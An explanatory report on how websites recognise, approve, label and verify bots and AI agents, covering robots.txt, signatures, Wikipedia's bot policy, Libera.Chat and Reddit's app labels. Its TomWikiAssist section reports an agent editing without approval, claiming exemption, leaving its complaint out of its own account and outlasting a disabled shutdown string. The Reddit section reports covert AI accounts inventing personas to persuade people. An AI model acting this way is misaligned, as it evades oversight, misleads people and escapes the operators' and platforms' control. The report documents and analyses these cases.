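# Allowlists, registries and identity credentials for AI agents on online platforms

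## Bots, agents and how websites recognise them

Websites and online communities use allowlists, registries and identity credentials to decide which software to let in and to find out who is responsible for it. An allowlist is a list of automated visitors or accounts that a site admits while it blocks or limits the rest. A registry is a maintained record of such visitors, with details such as who runs each one. A credential is a statement about one of them that can be checked and is signed by someone the checker trusts. Site owners have wanted some control of this kind since at least 1994, when Martijn Koster drew up rules for the programs that search engines send out. The need has grown now that AI systems shop, write and edit on websites with little supervision.

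### Bots and agents

A bot is software that acts on a website automatically, usually to do one fixed task. Examples include a crawler, which follows links from page to page and copies what it finds for a search engine, and a script that corrects the same misspelling on thousands of encyclopedia pages. The script's author could list in advance nearly everything it will do.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps online towards a goal. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish agents from chatbots and ordinary software. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with the person typing, an agent acts on outside things such as a flight-booking site. It can also work from vague instructions such as "somewhere quiet near the station", while ordinary software, including bots, needs exact ones. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*,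 add that today's agents acquire passwords and keys, build up memory, and take irreversible actions at machine speed.

A website can review and test a bot's task before approving it. An agent may have no set task to review, in which case the website is approving a general ability that different people will use for different goals.

The automated share of web traffic depends heavily on what one counts. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic between websites and their visitors, found that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026 (Osmonbekov, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, 2026). Cloudflare Radar's *Traffic Worldwide* compares bots and humans only on requests for HTML, the format of web pages. Across all requests, including images and scripts, the automated share was 35.49% from July to September 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet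 Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data. The most likely reason for the gap is that a person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts with each page, while a crawler often fetches only the page.

So "more than half of page requests" is a fair summary of Cloudflare's numbers. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, uses the wording "more than 50% of traffic on the Internet", which is too broad for those numbers. Other companies see different parts of the web. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* puts automated traffic at 53% for 2025. The network company Fastly put it at 29% for the third quarter of that year, as The Manila Times reported in *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026).

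Few of these visitors are agents in the sense used here. Osmonbekov cites the security firm HUMAN's finding that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, but *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same firm's data, describes this traffic as still a tiny percentage of the total. All these counts are also somewhat uncertain, because detectors catch software that names itself or matches a known pattern, and agents that drive an ordinary browser often do neither. Reclassification can also change the numbers. On 24 September 2026, Cloudflare's automated share jumped by about two percentage points, with step changes on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it labels as automated.

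### Four parties behind one booking

Suppose Ana asks a travel assistant to book her two nights in Porto for under 300 euros. The AI laboratory that trained the assistant's underlying model is the model's developer. The travel start-up that built the assistant around that model and keeps it running is the operator. Ana is the user, the person the agent acts for. The hotel's booking site is the platform.

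One party can hold more than one of these roles. Google trains models and also runs agents on them. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home on a downloaded model and has it post comments in a forum is both operator and user, and the model's developer may never know about it. Cloudflare Radar's directory of known bots has a field that shows who can control each bot. "Direct" access means that the operator controls the bot, and "intermediary" access means that end users can.

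Each party has different information about the booking. Ana knows what she asked for, but perhaps not which sites the agent visited on the way. The start-up has her account and card details and can keep a log of every step. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives the text the model processes and knows the start-up as a paying customer, but probably doesn't know Ana by name. The hotel has Ana's name as the guest, a card number, a network address and whatever identifying information the software supplied. The booking form doesn't show that a program filled it in or whose program it was.

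Suppose the agent books forty rooms. The hotel bears the loss, but the start-up running the agent has the records that would explain it. Many of the mechanisms described in the rest of this report exist to give platforms some of the information that operators hold.

The start-up may be running thousands of copies of its agent at once. Chan and colleagues call each copy an agent instance, with its own user, history and tools, and point out that two instances of the same agent may deserve different treatment. If a hotel bars the start-up because of one abusive customer, it also bars Ana. To bar only the abusive customer, the hotel needs a way to tell instances apart.

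### The older signs, and who can fake them

Websites commonly recognise automated visitors by user-agent string, IP address and reverse DNS, all of which have "limitations and deficiencies" (Nottingham, 2025, *Web Bot Auth*). They also traditionally use accounts and a file named robots.txt.

The user-agent string is a line of text that a browser or bot sends with each request to identify itself. According to Google, the string for Google-Agent, its agent for carrying out users' requests, looks like Chrome's but has the words "compatible; Google-Agent" and a link to an explanatory page inserted in the middle. Anyone can fake the string, either by deleting the inserted words to look like ordinary Chrome or by copying them to look like Google's agent. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, also says the string can be faked,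 and adds that an agent may really be using Chrome's underlying software and so have some reason to present itself as Chrome. According to TechnologyChecker, bots gave their browser as Chrome in 78.6% of cases in June 2026, compared with 68.3% for humans.

An IP address is a number that shows where a request comes from and where the site should send its reply. Several large operators publish the ranges of addresses their software uses, so that a site can check a request's address against them. OpenAI keeps a separate list for each of its four main bots, including GPTBot, which collects training material, and ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when needed to answer a person's question. Addresses are much harder to fake than names. A sender can put a false return address on a packet of data, but the site's reply then goes to the address's true holder, and the visit cannot continue without it.

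An IP address doesn't reliably identify who is behind a request. Companies rent addresses from cloud providers and later give them up, so lists go stale, and unrelated customers may share one address. One of Google's lists covers requests that come from features on its cloud customers' websites, so a match is evidence that Google's machines sent the request, but not that Google decided to send it. An agent that runs on Ana's laptop uses her home connection, so it has the same address as she does. Operators who want to stay unknown don't publish a list at all.

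Websites can use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, to check whether a visitor is the bot it claims to be. A forward lookup turns a name into an address, and a reverse lookup turns an address into a name. Whoever controls an address also controls its reverse entry, so a spammer can enter Google's name there. Google (2006) therefore told site owners to do both lookups, and its current instructions still do. For example, a reverse lookup of 66.249.66.1 gives crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com. The site owner checks that this name ends in a domain that belongs to Google, then does a forward lookup on the name and gets 66.249.66.1 again. An impostor fails the forward lookup because only Google can write the forward entries for googlebot.com. The double lookup is a good test of a claim to be Google, but it works only for operators that maintain such entries, and it identifies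 the company without identifying the user who sent the agent.

Many platforms ask visitors to open an account before they post or buy. An account gives the platform a history to check and something to suspend. But anyone can open one, often under a pseudonym, and one person can open hundreds to pass for a crowd, known as a Sybil attack. An agent can also log in as its user. If Ana gives her agent the password to her hotel loyalty account, the hotel's records will show only Ana. Businesses do much the same with their own agents. According to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while the rest let them use shared access keys or staff members' logins. In 2026, unidentified agents turned up among the editors of wikis.

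The last of the older signs, robots.txt, comes from the site rather than the visitor. It is a text file at a fixed place on the site, where the owner lists which parts crawlers may visit. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out the format. Each group of rules starts with a crawler's name, or with an asterisk for all other crawlers, so the hotel could let a search engine read its room descriptions and ask it to stay out of the booking pages. A crawler may visit any part of the site if the file doesn't exist, but it must assume that everything is off limits if it can't reach the file because the server has failed.

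Any crawler can ignore robots.txt, and the standard states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The rules also depend on the name a crawler gives itself, since it looks for the group of rules that matches that name. Using the file also has a small drawback, because listing a private page there makes its location public.

Some large operators don't think robots.txt applies to their agents. Google's user-triggered fetchers, which include Google-Agent, generally ignore it because a person asked for the page. OpenAI writes that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User for the same reason. This reasoning has some merit, since nobody expects Ana's browser to consult robots.txt before it opens a page. But the hotel's owner may have written the rule to keep software of any kind away from the booking form, and robots.txt can't enforce that.

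### Keys and signatures

Digital signatures let an operator identify itself in a way that a stranger cannot copy. The operator's software generates two long, mathematically linked numbers called keys. The operator keeps the secret key and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the software puts the message and the secret key through a formula that produces the signature, a short code that fits only that message. Anyone can then use a second formula to check whether the message, the signature and the public key match. If somebody changes "one room" to "forty rooms" after the signing, the check fails. If the keys are long enough, nobody can work out the secret key from the public key in any useful time.

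A password is weaker than a signature, which the signer can make without sharing its secret key. The visitor has to send a password to the site at each login, and a thief who breaks into the site may be able to use it elsewhere.

A valid signature proves only that someone who held the secret key signed the message. Somebody must still connect the key to a name to show whose it is. The start-up could publish its public key on its own web domain, or a body that the hotel trusts could issue a signed credential stating that the key belongs to the start-up. Anyone who steals the secret key can sign as well as its owner can. An eavesdropper can also resend a signed request unaltered. To prevent this, signers commonly include the time and the name of the receiving site in what they sign.

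### Authentication and authorization

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request, and authorization means deciding what the requester is allowed to do. When the hotel checks the start-up's signature, it authenticates the start-up. Even if the signature is valid, the hotel still has to decide whether the start-up's agent may reserve a room, cancel a booking or download the whole price list.

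The hotel decides what visitors may do on its site, while Ana has decided that the agent may book two nights in her name for under 300 euros. This grant of limited authority from a user to an agent is called a delegation, and none of the older signs can express it. The hotel could recognise the start-up with certainty and still accept a 900-euro booking that Ana never wanted.

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the existing standards and judged authentication the most mature part of the field. They found authorization and delegation only partly covered, for simple cases. They also stress that even a credential that proves an agent's identity beyond doubt can't guarantee what the agent will do next, however well the credential is engineered, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

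### Four questions for every mechanism

Chan and colleagues group their proposed tools by three functions: attributing actions to agents and the people behind them, shaping how agents deal with others, and detecting and repairing harm. The four questions below follow these functions fairly closely, with one added for people who encounter an agent they didn't ask for.

1. Who is behind the agent? A good answer leads from an action to an operator or a user who can be made to answer for it. The name need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could hold it and release it when, for instance, a legal case requires it.

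2. What may it do? This covers the platform's rules and the user's instructions, and also whether anything enforces them. A spending limit that exists only in Ana's message to her assistant binds the agent only as far as the agent follows instructions.

3. Can people tell that it is software? User-agent strings and addresses sit in server logs, where technicians can read them. If Ana's agent goes on to post a review of the hotel, other guests see a name and some text. They need a label, a visible mark that the account or message is automated.

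4. Can anyone stop it? The hotel can refuse the agent's requests or close its account, and that protects the hotel. The agent keeps running and can try the hotel next door, until the start-up, or whoever else controls the machine it runs on, switches it off.

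## Approval before an agent may act

A platform can settle some of these matters before a program acts. English Wikipedia does this with bots, which have edited the encyclopedia since 2002. Almost anyone may edit an article there, but anyone who wants to use a bot to do it needs permission from other volunteers first. Wikipedia's bot policy gives three reasons for the stricter treatment. Bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a broken or misused bot can cause severe disruption.

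### From request to bot flag

The policy treats a program as a bot if it needs no human decisions after it is launched. Tools that suggest changes and leave each decision to a person count as "assisted editing" and usually need no approval. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with programming experience, rules on unclear cases and handles all approval requests. Anyone who wants to join must advertise their candidacy on several busy discussion pages. After seven days, an uninvolved bureaucrat, a senior volunteer who can grant special rights to accounts, closes the discussion.

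Suppose an editor named Marek has written a program that removes deleted categories from articles. He should already be in good standing and have experience of this kind of work. He opens a separate account for the program, with a name such as MarekBot, so that anyone who sees its edits knows software made them. The bot's user page has to carry a bot notice and point prominently to Marek's account. He may try a few edits on a test page or run the program on his own user pages, but it can't edit articles yet.

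Marek then files a public request. He states exactly what the bot will do, whether it runs by itself or with manual help, and how often and how fast it will edit. He also links to discussions in which other editors agreed they want the job done. He must show that the bot is harmless and useful, doesn't waste the site's resources, follows the other policies and explains its edits clearly. Publishing the source code is optional.

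Next, a member of the group typically approves a short trial and sets its terms. The bot must run slowly enough for people to review its edits, and Marek has to check them and repair any mistakes. If problems appear, the group can extend the trial until the community is confident in the bot. Other editors can comment throughout. According to the policy, decisions made by a few people on a page few others read have often caused disputes once the wider community found out, so the group often asks operators to announce their requests where affected editors will see them.

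The group can approve the task or decline it for lack of consensus, and it closes stale requests. It sometimes skips the trial. It can quickly approve simple, uncontroversial tasks, especially if it trusts the operator, or quickly decline tasks that are controversial or of a kind it often declines. All closed requests stay in a public archive, so anyone can later compare what a bot does with what its operator promised.

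After an approval, a bureaucrat adds the account to the "bot" user group, a status editors call the bot flag. The flag lifts some of the software's technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from "recent changes", the list in which volunteers look for vandalism and mistakes. Bot edits would otherwise make the list hard to read, but hiding them means that fewer people see what the bot does, so the trial may be the last time anyone looks at its edits closely.

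### What the approval allows

The group approves a bot only for particular tasks. Marek can fix errors in his program without asking, but he needs a new approval if he wants it to remove deleted files as well as deleted categories. The operator of a bot that archives old discussions for one group of editors can change how old a discussion must be, but should file another request before the bot starts archiving a different group's page.

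A generally accepted norm also limits bots to twenty edits a minute unless they have explicit approval to go faster. Under the policy, operators should run bots more slowly when a job isn't urgent, so a bot that renames categories should edit more slowly than one that reverts vandalism.

The policy generally bars unsupervised bots from correcting spelling, because an apparent mistake may be a quotation, a name or a regional variant. The same rule applies to other changes that depend on context. An operator can get an exception by showing that there will be no false positives, or by getting the community to agree that the task can run without supervision. Vandalism-fighting bots operate under the second kind of exception, with an error rate that the community has accepted.

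A bot may also act on other editors' instructions, which makes it necessary to distinguish the bot's operator from the user requesting the edit. Under the policy, such a bot should preferably edit through the user's own account, using OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise software without giving it their password. If the bot uses its own account instead, it must publicly name the Wikipedia user who requested the edit and must have verified that user in a way that is hard to fake. The user must also know enough to judge whether the edit is acceptable.

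The operator is responsible for the account's edits, no matter who gives the instructions, and has to repair any damage from a malfunction. Operators must answer questions promptly and politely, and they shouldn't use the bot's account to do it. Most of this doesn't require anyone's legal name. Marek can be a pseudonym, and the policy warns that dealing with complaints by email can compromise anonymity. He is answerable because he has an account with a history, which he presumably wants to keep.

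Bots with administrator rights face tighter rules because they can do far more damage. Only an administrator may run one, and that person must show the code to any member of the group or any other administrator who asks. If the administrator loses those rights, the bot usually loses them too.

Many bots have a stop button on their user page. If there isn't one or it doesn't work, any administrator can block the account. Editors can also request a review of a bot's approval, which may lead to new conditions or revocation. The Bot Approvals Group has no authority over operators, so complaints about an operator's conduct go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute process. If a bot and its operator are both inactive for two years, the bot loses its flag and approvals after a week's notice, and an operator who returns has to apply again.

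### How Wikipedia's bots have behaved

Bots do a lot of Wikipedia's routine work. One bot, Lsjbot, had created a million short articles across several language editions by 2013. By one estimate, bots were dealing with half of all vandalism by the mid-2010s. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, a team that included Jeffrey Nickerson, a professor there, used the site's detailed records to map every function bots perform and sort the bots into roles. "Fixers", for example, repair things such as broken links. Other bots tag pages, send notifications or archive discussions.

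Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues studied the activity of Wikipedia's bots from 2001 to 2010 and found that the bots had longer and more reciprocal exchanges with each other than human editors did. Some were conflicts in which one bot kept undoing another's work. Many of these conflicts ended in 2013, after Wikipedia changed how it handles links between versions of an article in different languages.

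Approving bots one at a time can miss conflicts between them. A trial shows whether a bot does its own job properly, but two bots can each do what their operators intended and still make conflicting edits to the same page. Other editors can raise such problems during the approval request, and the public record helps them work out whose bot is involved. This is only a partial solution because it depends on somebody noticing the conflict.

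### TomWikiAssist

The Wikipedian's blog post *TomWikiAssist* reports that in the first week of March 2026 an AI agent began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting through a new account named TomWikiAssist. The agent used Claude, a model from Anthropic, and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its own. It wrote several new articles, including ones on "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that editors initially accepted some of its changes.

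The agent later wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone objected, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). But The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK both date its first edits to the first week of March, and volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated around 6 March, so it probably went unnoticed for only a few days.

A volunteer called SecretSpectre noticed the account first, according to ForkLog. When SecretSpectre contacted it, the agent replied immediately that it was an AI. It then added a disclosure to its user page, which included the sentence "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add." Under the bot policy, though, the operator is responsible for an automated account, and nobody on Wikipedia yet knew who the operator was.

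The account had disclosed that it was an AI agent, but it had no approval as a bot, and the guideline then in force prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude, to try to shut the agent down, and the agent went silent. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes this as the first time editors had blocked the account of a self-proclaimed AI agent.

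A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page. Less than a week later, Lebleu went back to the agent's talk page to ask what the agent had been for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. *The Interrogation*, a blog post of 12 March (TomWikiAssist, 2026), includes the agent's reply. The agent said that its operator, "Bryan", had set a general direction, but that it had picked the articles itself and Bryan hadn't reviewed the edits before they went live. On the talk page, it also volunteered what it said was Bryan's full name.

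Another editor then posted the shutdown string again, and this time the agent kept going. It posted a complaint on its talk page under a heading that included "Conduct concerns". It accused the editor of using a slur for robots ("clanker") and of harassing it with the string, and it treated requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private person. Because the block kept it from filing a formal complaint, it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one for it. An administrator responded by removing its access to the talk page.

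In its blog post the agent called the original block "fair", criticised the questioning that followed and left out the complaint it had made. It also wrote that the shutdown string didn't affect its responses, but The Wikipedian reports that the string worked the first time. The editor who had posted it searched the project's public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. If that is right, the operator disabled the shutdown string.

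404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* brought the case to a wider audience. The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. Jacobs told 404 Media that Wikipedia was missing important things and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding them. He called the block an overreaction and objected to the editors trying to find out who was behind the account. He also said that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the blog posts are poor evidence of what it would do unprompted. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as "surprised how upset some people got".

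The agent gave editors a name, which it could have made up. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing other people's real identities, and The Wikipedian asks whether any human is responsible when an agent does so. The approval process avoids these problems because an operator identifies their Wikipedia account before the bot starts work, and other editors can hold that account responsible without learning who is behind it.

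Some editors doubted that an autonomous agent was running the account. Bluerasberry and colleagues thought a human probably controlled it, but added that setting up an agent to edit without further human help would now be cheap and easy. Who was in control makes little difference to stopping bad edits, since the bot policy already treats careless high-speed editing the same whether it comes from a bot, a person with a script or a person working by hand. It matters more for deciding who is responsible, because Jacobs said he wanted the agent to add articles, while the agent maintained that it had chosen which ones.

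Soon afterwards, on 19 March, editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind that was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary home internet connections, so its network addresses looked like those of unrelated households. When editors challenged it, the account stopped without giving an explanation or naming its operator, and an administrator blocked it.

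### Why speed limits miss a slow agent

Wikipedia requires approval for any bot that edits articles, even one that makes a single edit a week, so TomWikiAssist was clearly in breach. But a slow bot is harder to notice than an unapproved bot of the older kind, which makes hundreds of similar edits in an hour. Much of the policy assumes that faster pattern. For example, it includes a norm of twenty edits a minute and requires approval for anyone who creates pages on a large scale with automated tools. The policy doesn't define "large-scale", but when somebody suggested "anything more than 25 or 50", nobody opposed it.

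The agent named three articles it had written, which a keen human editor could produce in a week. The Wikipedian found that it had matched human editors' pace and volume, although it described itself as "editing at scale". Volunteers caught it because patrollers read every new article and recognised the prose, not because of its speed. An agent that only adds occasional paragraphs to existing articles wouldn't go through that check.

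Editors had been arguing about this since mid-February, in a discussion titled "AI agents are coming" that drew more than 140 comments. Some thought the existing rule on bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that an agent can do harm without editing quickly. I find the second group more convincing on detection, though the policy's wording supports the first.

Speed still matters because it affects how much damage an agent can do. Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and disrupt far more than a person could, even one with AI help. A cap on edits limits that kind of damage, but it does much less against a thousand agents with separate accounts, each writing one article a week.

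If Jacobs had applied for approval, an honest application would almost certainly have failed. He would have had to state precisely what the agent would do, but the agent was meant to find the gaps itself. The policy also doesn't allow unsupervised bots to correct spelling, because that depends on context, and writing an article depends on context far more.

The agent argued that it should be free to edit outside the bot policy because an AI agent is more than a bot and different from one. It had a point about the difference, but that difference is a reason for more supervision after approval. Marek's program will treat its ten-thousandth category much as it treated its tenth, so the group can learn a lot from a trial of fifty edits. The group learns less from an agent's trial, because the agent may meet a subject in its second week that never came up in the trial, and its operator can change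 the model or the instructions. The bot flag makes supervision after approval harder because it hides edits from recent changes.

### The guideline on AI text

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that avoids the problem of speed by regulating the text. It prohibits using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents, to generate or rewrite article content. The rule applies to any amount of text, whether an agent adds it or a person pastes it from a chatbot. It replaced a narrower guideline that, according to Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026), only prohibited generating articles "from scratch".

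There are two exceptions. Editors may ask an LLM to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*).

Lebleu, who had blocked TomWikiAssist, proposed the guideline with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who remove poor AI-generated material. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* gives the vote as 40 to 2, which is consistent with Adair's figure of more than 40 participants. Beutler Ink says the guideline was not a reaction to the agent, although the vote came two weeks after the block. Lebleu described a broader change of mood, from cautious optimism about AI to worry.

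Enforcement still depends on recognising AI text. An automatic filter has checked new Wikipedia edits for signs of it since December 2025, and since September 2026 the site's visual editor has warned people who paste in text with traces of a chatbot's formatting data. The warning is meant for people, and an agent that sends its edits straight to the site's servers would probably never see it. The guideline also covers only article content, so it hardly applies to an agent that argues on talk pages. Some agents also act without asking for approval. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's host, attributed unapproved edits to OpenAI agents, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*.

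### Libera.Chat's broader ban

Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) sets out rules for its network of text chat rooms, which is popular with open-source software projects. Bots must not join a chat room, or "channel", without permission from the people who run it. Staff assume that an LLM may at any moment take any action that the software around it allows. They may also ban software that is prone to breaking these rules because of misconfiguration.

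Together, these rules forbid any agent that can join channels on its own, even if it has never done so and its operator has told it not to. This is much stricter than the approach of Wikipedia, which assesses a bot's intended task and then monitors its behavior for a while. The stricter rule suits a chat network, where one unwanted visitor can disrupt a conversation in seconds and nobody can undo the interruption as they could revert an edit. However, it also excludes agents that would have behaved well.

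The July meeting took up the subject because people kept deploying agents built with OpenClaw and a similar program, Hermes, despite the rules. Some may not have known the rules, but several operators had emailed the staff to say they believed their software was exempt. Those emails at least gave the staff someone to talk to. TomWikiAssist had also claimed, in much the same way, to be exempt from Wikipedia's rules.

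The meeting decided against naming the forbidden programs in the policy, on the grounds that agents and their operators tend to assume the rest of a policy doesn't apply to them if they aren't on its list of examples. Such a list would also go out of date quickly, because new agent programs appear all the time. The staff chose instead to explain the existing rules more clearly in the network's FAQ and to reconsider the policy in January 2027.

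People at the meeting also discussed "bot mode", a forthcoming feature that tags every message from an automated account. They quickly leaned towards requiring it for bots that send LLM-generated messages, but found it harder to decide whether to require it for all bots. Some worried that a recommendation would be unenforceable, but the group also didn't want a requirement that staff would deliberately enforce only weakly. They postponed that decision to January as well.

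## Labels that show an account is automated

A label, such as the tag in Libera.Chat's planned bot mode, lets readers decide how much attention to pay to an automated account. Labelling a bot is much less work for a platform than approving one is for Wikipedia's volunteers, because the platform doesn't have to judge whether the bot does its job well.

### How an account gets its label

An account may carry a label because its operator declared it automated or registered it with the platform, or because the platform detected automation.

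Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, relies on owners to declare that their accounts are automated. An owner ticks a box in the profile settings, and the software then labels the account. Bluesky, a rival network, also lets operators label their own accounts. Independent groups on Bluesky run services that can label other people's accounts, including bots whose operators haven't declared them. Only users who subscribe to a service see its labels.

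X, formerly Twitter, says in its guidance for developers that "Automated accounts must be labeled." The operator switches the label on in the account settings and links the bot to the account of the person who manages it, so readers have someone to complain to. X's authenticity rules also make users responsible for any outside application they allow to use their account. X may put a notice on an account if it detects unusual activity, and in October 2026 it said it might ask flagged accounts to complete a "liveness check", a test meant to prove that the user is a real person, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026).

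Telegram, a messaging app, makes bots a separate type of account. An operator registers a bot through Telegram's BotFather tool, which issues a secret token that the program uses to log in. The bot can't message anyone who hasn't contacted it first, and its username normally ends in "bot". Registering this way declares the account to be a bot, so the operator can't forget to do it. But Telegram also lets programmers write software that runs an ordinary user account, which looks like a person's.

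On all four platforms, readers can be fairly sure that a labeled account involves software, but they can infer much less from a missing label, since an operator may not have disclosed the automation.

### The hidden accounts on r/changemyview

A well-publicised case of the second kind occurred in r/changemyview, a community (or "subreddit") on Reddit. Members post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. For about four months from November 2024, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there through accounts that posed as ordinary members. The subreddit's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its volunteer moderators only afterwards.

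The moderators counted 13 accounts, while 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* puts the number of bots in the "dozens". One of the 13 accounts claimed to be a rape victim, and another claimed to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The researchers compared three ways of writing the replies. In one, the model was given only the post it was answering. In another, it also received a second model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's earlier comments. For the third, the researchers trained a model on comments that had already won deltas. According to their draft paper, the AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as human replies, and no member said they suspected that AI had written them.

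The comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. Willison, a software developer who examined the researchers' instructions to the model, pointed out that they let it "make up a persona" and describe past experiences it had never had. The result may therefore reflect the advantage of inventing a life story more than any advantage of AI. The experiment also didn't show any readers labelled replies, so it can't establish whether a label would have made the replies less persuasive. It does show that readers can't be relied on to spot such accounts, even in a community devoted to careful argument.

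Ben Lee, Reddit's top lawyer, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published. Social Media Today writes that the researchers published the results in April 2025, but it is probably referring to the draft.

### Reddit's App label

After the experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users in a post reproduced by Social Media Today that the company would need to know whether they were human and, in some places, whether they were adults, but that it never wanted to know their names. In February 2026 he told investors that trust erodes if people can't easily tell a real person's recommendation from a bot's, according to a MarketBeat transcript (2026). Reddit also has money at stake, because OpenAI and Google's parent company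 pay to use its forum conversations, which are worth less if bots wrote them.

Huffman announced the new system on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get one of two labels. "Developer Platform App" marks software built with Reddit's own tools, which run under Reddit's control. "App" marks other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or whose developers have registered them. (Reddit uses "developer" for whoever writes the app, usually the operator in the terms used here.)

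Reddit used all three routes to attach the labels. It already labelled apps on its own platform. It asked the operators of other bots to register, partly to know how to contact them, and offered a possible payment for moving to its platform if they registered by the end of June. It also notified accounts that it had itself identified as apps. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) adds that Reddit encouraged people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use.

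That advice exists because many accounts are partly automated. A moderator may use a script for repetitive work but write every comment by hand. According to PPC Land (2026), such an account could still receive the label if it shows signs of automation. Huffman acknowledged the problem and indicated that Reddit would try to separate fully automated accounts from those in which a person keeps meaningful control. An agent that drafts posts for its user to approve would fall between the two.

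Reports differ on where readers see the label. Help Net Security says that Reddit used to label the content that apps posted, but moved the label to account profiles on 31 March. Social Media Today describes it as part of the username. People reading a long thread are more likely to notice a label in the username, which appears beside each comment, than one on a profile they have little reason to open.

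Reddit's label covers accounts, not text. If a person pastes in a chatbot's answer, Reddit doesn't label it, although individual subreddits can make their own rules. Wikipedia's March guideline takes nearly the opposite approach, restricting AI text no matter who submits it. Reddit's approach is easier to enforce, but a comment without a label may still be AI-generated.

### Human checks

Reddit removes harmful bots instead of labelling them, and takes down about 100,000 accounts a day on average. PPC Land notes that this rate is long-standing and not a result of the new policy. The human checks are for accounts that Reddit suspects but can't classify.

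Signs that can prompt a check include unusually fast posting and what TechSpot calls technically anomalous activity. Huffman mentioned "web agents", meaning software that browses Reddit without being registered as an app. Reddit also planned to consider users' reports, including comments accusing an account of being a bot. It said checks would be rare and would not apply to most users.

Reddit described three methods for the check:

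- A passkey is a login key stored on a person's device, which the person usually unlocks with a touch, a face scan or a PIN. It requires no identity document. But in Reddit's own description, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, it shows only that "a human probably did something", and one person could use passkeys to vouch for many accounts.
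- A biometric service run by another company, such as World ID, can establish that the user is a distinct person without giving Reddit a name. Huffman said the internet needs services like this.
- A government ID service is the method Reddit likes least. It planned to use one only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

An account that can't pass "may be restricted", which Social Media Today takes to include possible bans for undeclared bots. The announcement described no safeguards against people reporting an account as a bot because they dislike its opinions, and users raised this concern immediately. They also worried about accounts being flagged by mistake. One said that Instagram had wrongly flagged hers as automated, and that she still couldn't get it back or reach a human to appeal to, even after sending in video recordings of herself.

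Even a correct result shows only that a person was available at that moment, not that the person writes the posts, because an operator can touch the passkey and then hand the account back to the agent. The check does slow down anyone who runs thousands of accounts, since someone has to answer each challenge.

### From labels to access

The most visible result since March has been registration, with about 14,000 apps registered by early October (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*). That number does not show how many unlabelled bots remain or whether readers trust Reddit more.

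Reddit then made registration a condition of access. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would close the public version of its API, the interface through which outside software reads and posts. On 12 January 2027 it will begin removing access for those who "haven't registered or engaged with us", according to its developer post, quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026). In March 2027 it will remove access for everyone else, so operators who registered must still move their bots to Reddit's own platform or obtain a written agreement. As late as August, Reddit had promised in a post to keep supporting limited public access.

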